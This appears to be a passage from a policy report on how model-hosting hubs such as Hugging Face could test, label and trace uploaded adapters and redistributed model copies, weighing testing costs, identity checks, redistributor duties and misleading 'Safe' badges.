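Casper and colleagues estimate that hubs may receive thousands of new models a day. If 2,000 arrived in a day and each needed a 330-prompt test, testers would have to load each adapter with the right base model, then generate and score 660,000 answers. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes a less demanding check for image adapters, which looks for signs of training on child sexual abuse material and doesn't require generating any images. The check doesn't cover abilities that arise when people combine adapters. The paper also points out that each hub has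 to decide what it will tolerate, because an adapter's harmfulness depends partly on how people are likely to use it.

Partnership on AI warns that reviewing files before upload could slow down makers who revise their files often, and could make a hub look more like a publisher than a neutral host. Uploaders could also go elsewhere. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), anyone can upload to Hugging Face or ModelScope, and ModelScope has no documented automated scanning even for malicious code. A hub could avoid some of these problems by listing new adapters as untested and testing them once they become popular.

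The hub would also have a conflict of interest. Popular models bring it visitors, so it has a reason to choose an easy test or overlook a failure. It would help if the hub published its method and failure rate and let outsiders repeat a sample of the tests. If the hub keeps some prompts secret to prevent cheating, an independent group should still see them.

### Verified identity for popular uploads

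Casper and colleagues mention "know-your-customer" checks, in which a company verifies its customers' identities, among the non-technical measures outside their agenda. A hub could adapt the idea by verifying the identity of anyone whose adapters pass a certain number of downloads. The maker could keep a public pseudonym, and the hub would reveal the real name only under a valid legal demand.

Requiring identity checks only above a download threshold would spare most hobbyists. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than 1% of Hugging Face models accounted for most downloads. But the hub would have to check and protect identity documents, and a leak could link people to sexual or political fiction they wrote under a pseudonym. Anonymity also protects satirists and researchers whose work might anger a government or an employer.

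Identity checks are also fairly easy to avoid. When Meta required people to share contact details to download Llama 3, some users refused, and others posted links to copies without the requirement. That case involved downloading a whole model, but adapter makers could also avoid checks by splitting their uploads between accounts or moving to a private channel. By the time an adapter reached the threshold, many people would already have it.

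A stable pseudonym may be enough to hold a maker accountable for ordinary rule-breaking, because a maker with thousands of followers would lose them if the hub closed the account. A real name matters more when a victim wants compensation or the police are investigating a crime. This is a reason to limit identity verification to popular adapters with a serious potential for harm, though someone would have to define that category.

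### Duties for large redistributors

A hub might focus on redistributors because a few accounts publish most of the compressed copies, at least of the whole uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. A hub could require accounts above a certain size to publish a conversion record with every copy and pass on the original records. It could also require them to review their copies when a hub removes the original for causing harm.

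Record-keeping would take these accounts little effort if their conversion software did it automatically. They could also influence makers. The largest redistributor, for example, could refuse requests to convert models that have no provenance record. Testing every model would take far more work. The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and could hardly investigate each one.

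Such a duty might spread redistribution across many small accounts below the threshold. Researchers may already be able to test this, because the second-largest account, which had published 11% of the copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models since 10a Labs collected its data. They could check how many of those models other accounts have replaced. Even if redistributors complied fully, they would pass on false records along with true ones.

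### When users mistake a badge for a guarantee

Hubs may want to reduce a long evaluation record to a simple badge, but users can read too much into a badge. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners, with the company's permission, by uploading files that could run malicious code. Two of these files used a format that none of the scanners supported, and the site labelled both "Safe". It also labelled some harmless files "Unsafe".

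The researchers then surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 39 (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that used scanners. Respondents' average comfort with loading a file in Keras, a machine-learning library, rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when a setting called "safe mode" was on, although the researchers had found ways around it. The survey was small, and it concerned malicious code rather than harmful conversation. But people who trust a "Safe" label on a file might also trust one on a companion persona, where safety is harder to define and test.

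A more honest label would describe the test: "No harmful answers to 330 requests with this base model version. Not tested in long conversations, with distressed users or alongside other adapters." The hub should remove the label whenever the maker changes the file, and show "not tested" when its software cannot run the adapter.
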